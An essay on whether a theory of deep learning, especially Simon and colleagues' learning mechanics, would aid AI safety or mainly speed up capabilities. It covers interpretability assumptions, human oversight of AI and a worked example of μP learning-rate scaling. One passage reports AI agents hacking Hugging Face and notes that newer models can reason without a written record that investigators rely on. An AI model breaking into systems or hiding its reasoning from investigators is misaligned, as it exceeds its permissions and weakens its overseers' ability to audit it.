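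Researchers have been looking for a theory of deep learning for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's successes are recent, that experiments are now cheap and precise, and that other sciences took just as long. They accept that a full account of large language models is far off, and hope in the meantime for "local theories" of particular parts of training.

The Alignment Forum post *quick paper review* reports that all but perhaps three or four research groups in the independent AI safety community have long given up on a theory of deep learning, though this is one writer's impression and not a survey. The review argues that learning mechanics has mostly produced more learning mechanics, explaining patterns that experimenters had already found. It adds that the theory doesn't try to work out which algorithm a particular network has learned, so nobody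 could use it to audit a model.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Simon and colleagues concede that their theory would be too low-level to explain what a network's computations mean. They leave that to mechanistic interpretability and want to test its assumptions, such as the idea that a model represents each concept as a direction. An overseer who combines two steering vectors relies on these assumptions, and Hewitt's experiments show that they can fail. If theorists could say when the assumptions hold, their work would help auditors even though it isn't an auditing method.

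Another objection is that AI systems may soon understand neural networks better than people do. Simon and colleagues answer that people will have to oversee AI unless they trust it to oversee itself, and that a theory people can understand would help. The reviewer calls this their weakest reply, largely because of doubts that current theory is useful.

Levine's account of current practice strengthens the reply. When AI agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators relied on the agents' written reasoning. But newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down. If investigators lose that record, they will need other ways to find out what a model is computing.

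### Whether theory speeds up AI development

Some people worry that theory will help companies build more capable systems before anyone knows how to control them. The clearest example of such theory is the maximal update parametrization (μP), the scaling that lets very wide networks keep learning features.

Each unit in a hidden layer adds up signals from the $N$ units in the layer before. The random weights at the start of training partly cancel in this sum. The changes that training makes to the weights do not, because they all push the output in the same direction. With an optimizer such as Adam, which moves each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$, one step changes the sum by an amount proportional to $\eta N$. If the network becomes four times as wide and $\eta$ stays the same, the step is about four times too large. For these layers, μP therefore sets

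$$\eta=\frac{\eta_0}{N}.$$

With $\eta_0=4$, the learning rate is 0.004 at a width of 1,000 and 0.001 at a width of 4,000. Engineers can therefore tune $\eta_0$ on a small model. If the large model takes a thousand times as much compute to train, trying 20 values on the small one takes 2% of the compute of one large training run, instead of the 20 large runs needed to try them on the large model.

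μP helps companies train large models, though how much is disputed. *quick paper review* treats it as the notable exception to theory's lack of practical results, but adds that engineers could have found such rules by experiment or from toy models. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that theory plays little part in everyday deep learning practice, and that the infinite-width argument doesn't fully explain why μP works so well at realistic sizes.

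Trial and error has driven AI progress so far, and theory has added little, as people often point out. But anyone who expects theory to make AI safer has reason to expect that to change. If theory becomes good enough to predict what a large model will learn, developers can use the predictions to make models more capable as well as safer.

Theory results differ in whom they help most. μP mainly saves money on training. Influence functions mainly help people investigate an existing model, and do little to make the next one cheaper. Singular learning theory is harder to classify because it could help developers choose data to shape what a model learns, whether to remove a dangerous ability or add a profitable one.

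Funders can't always make this distinction in advance. μP came from asking when the features of a very wide network change during training, which an alignment researcher might also want to know.
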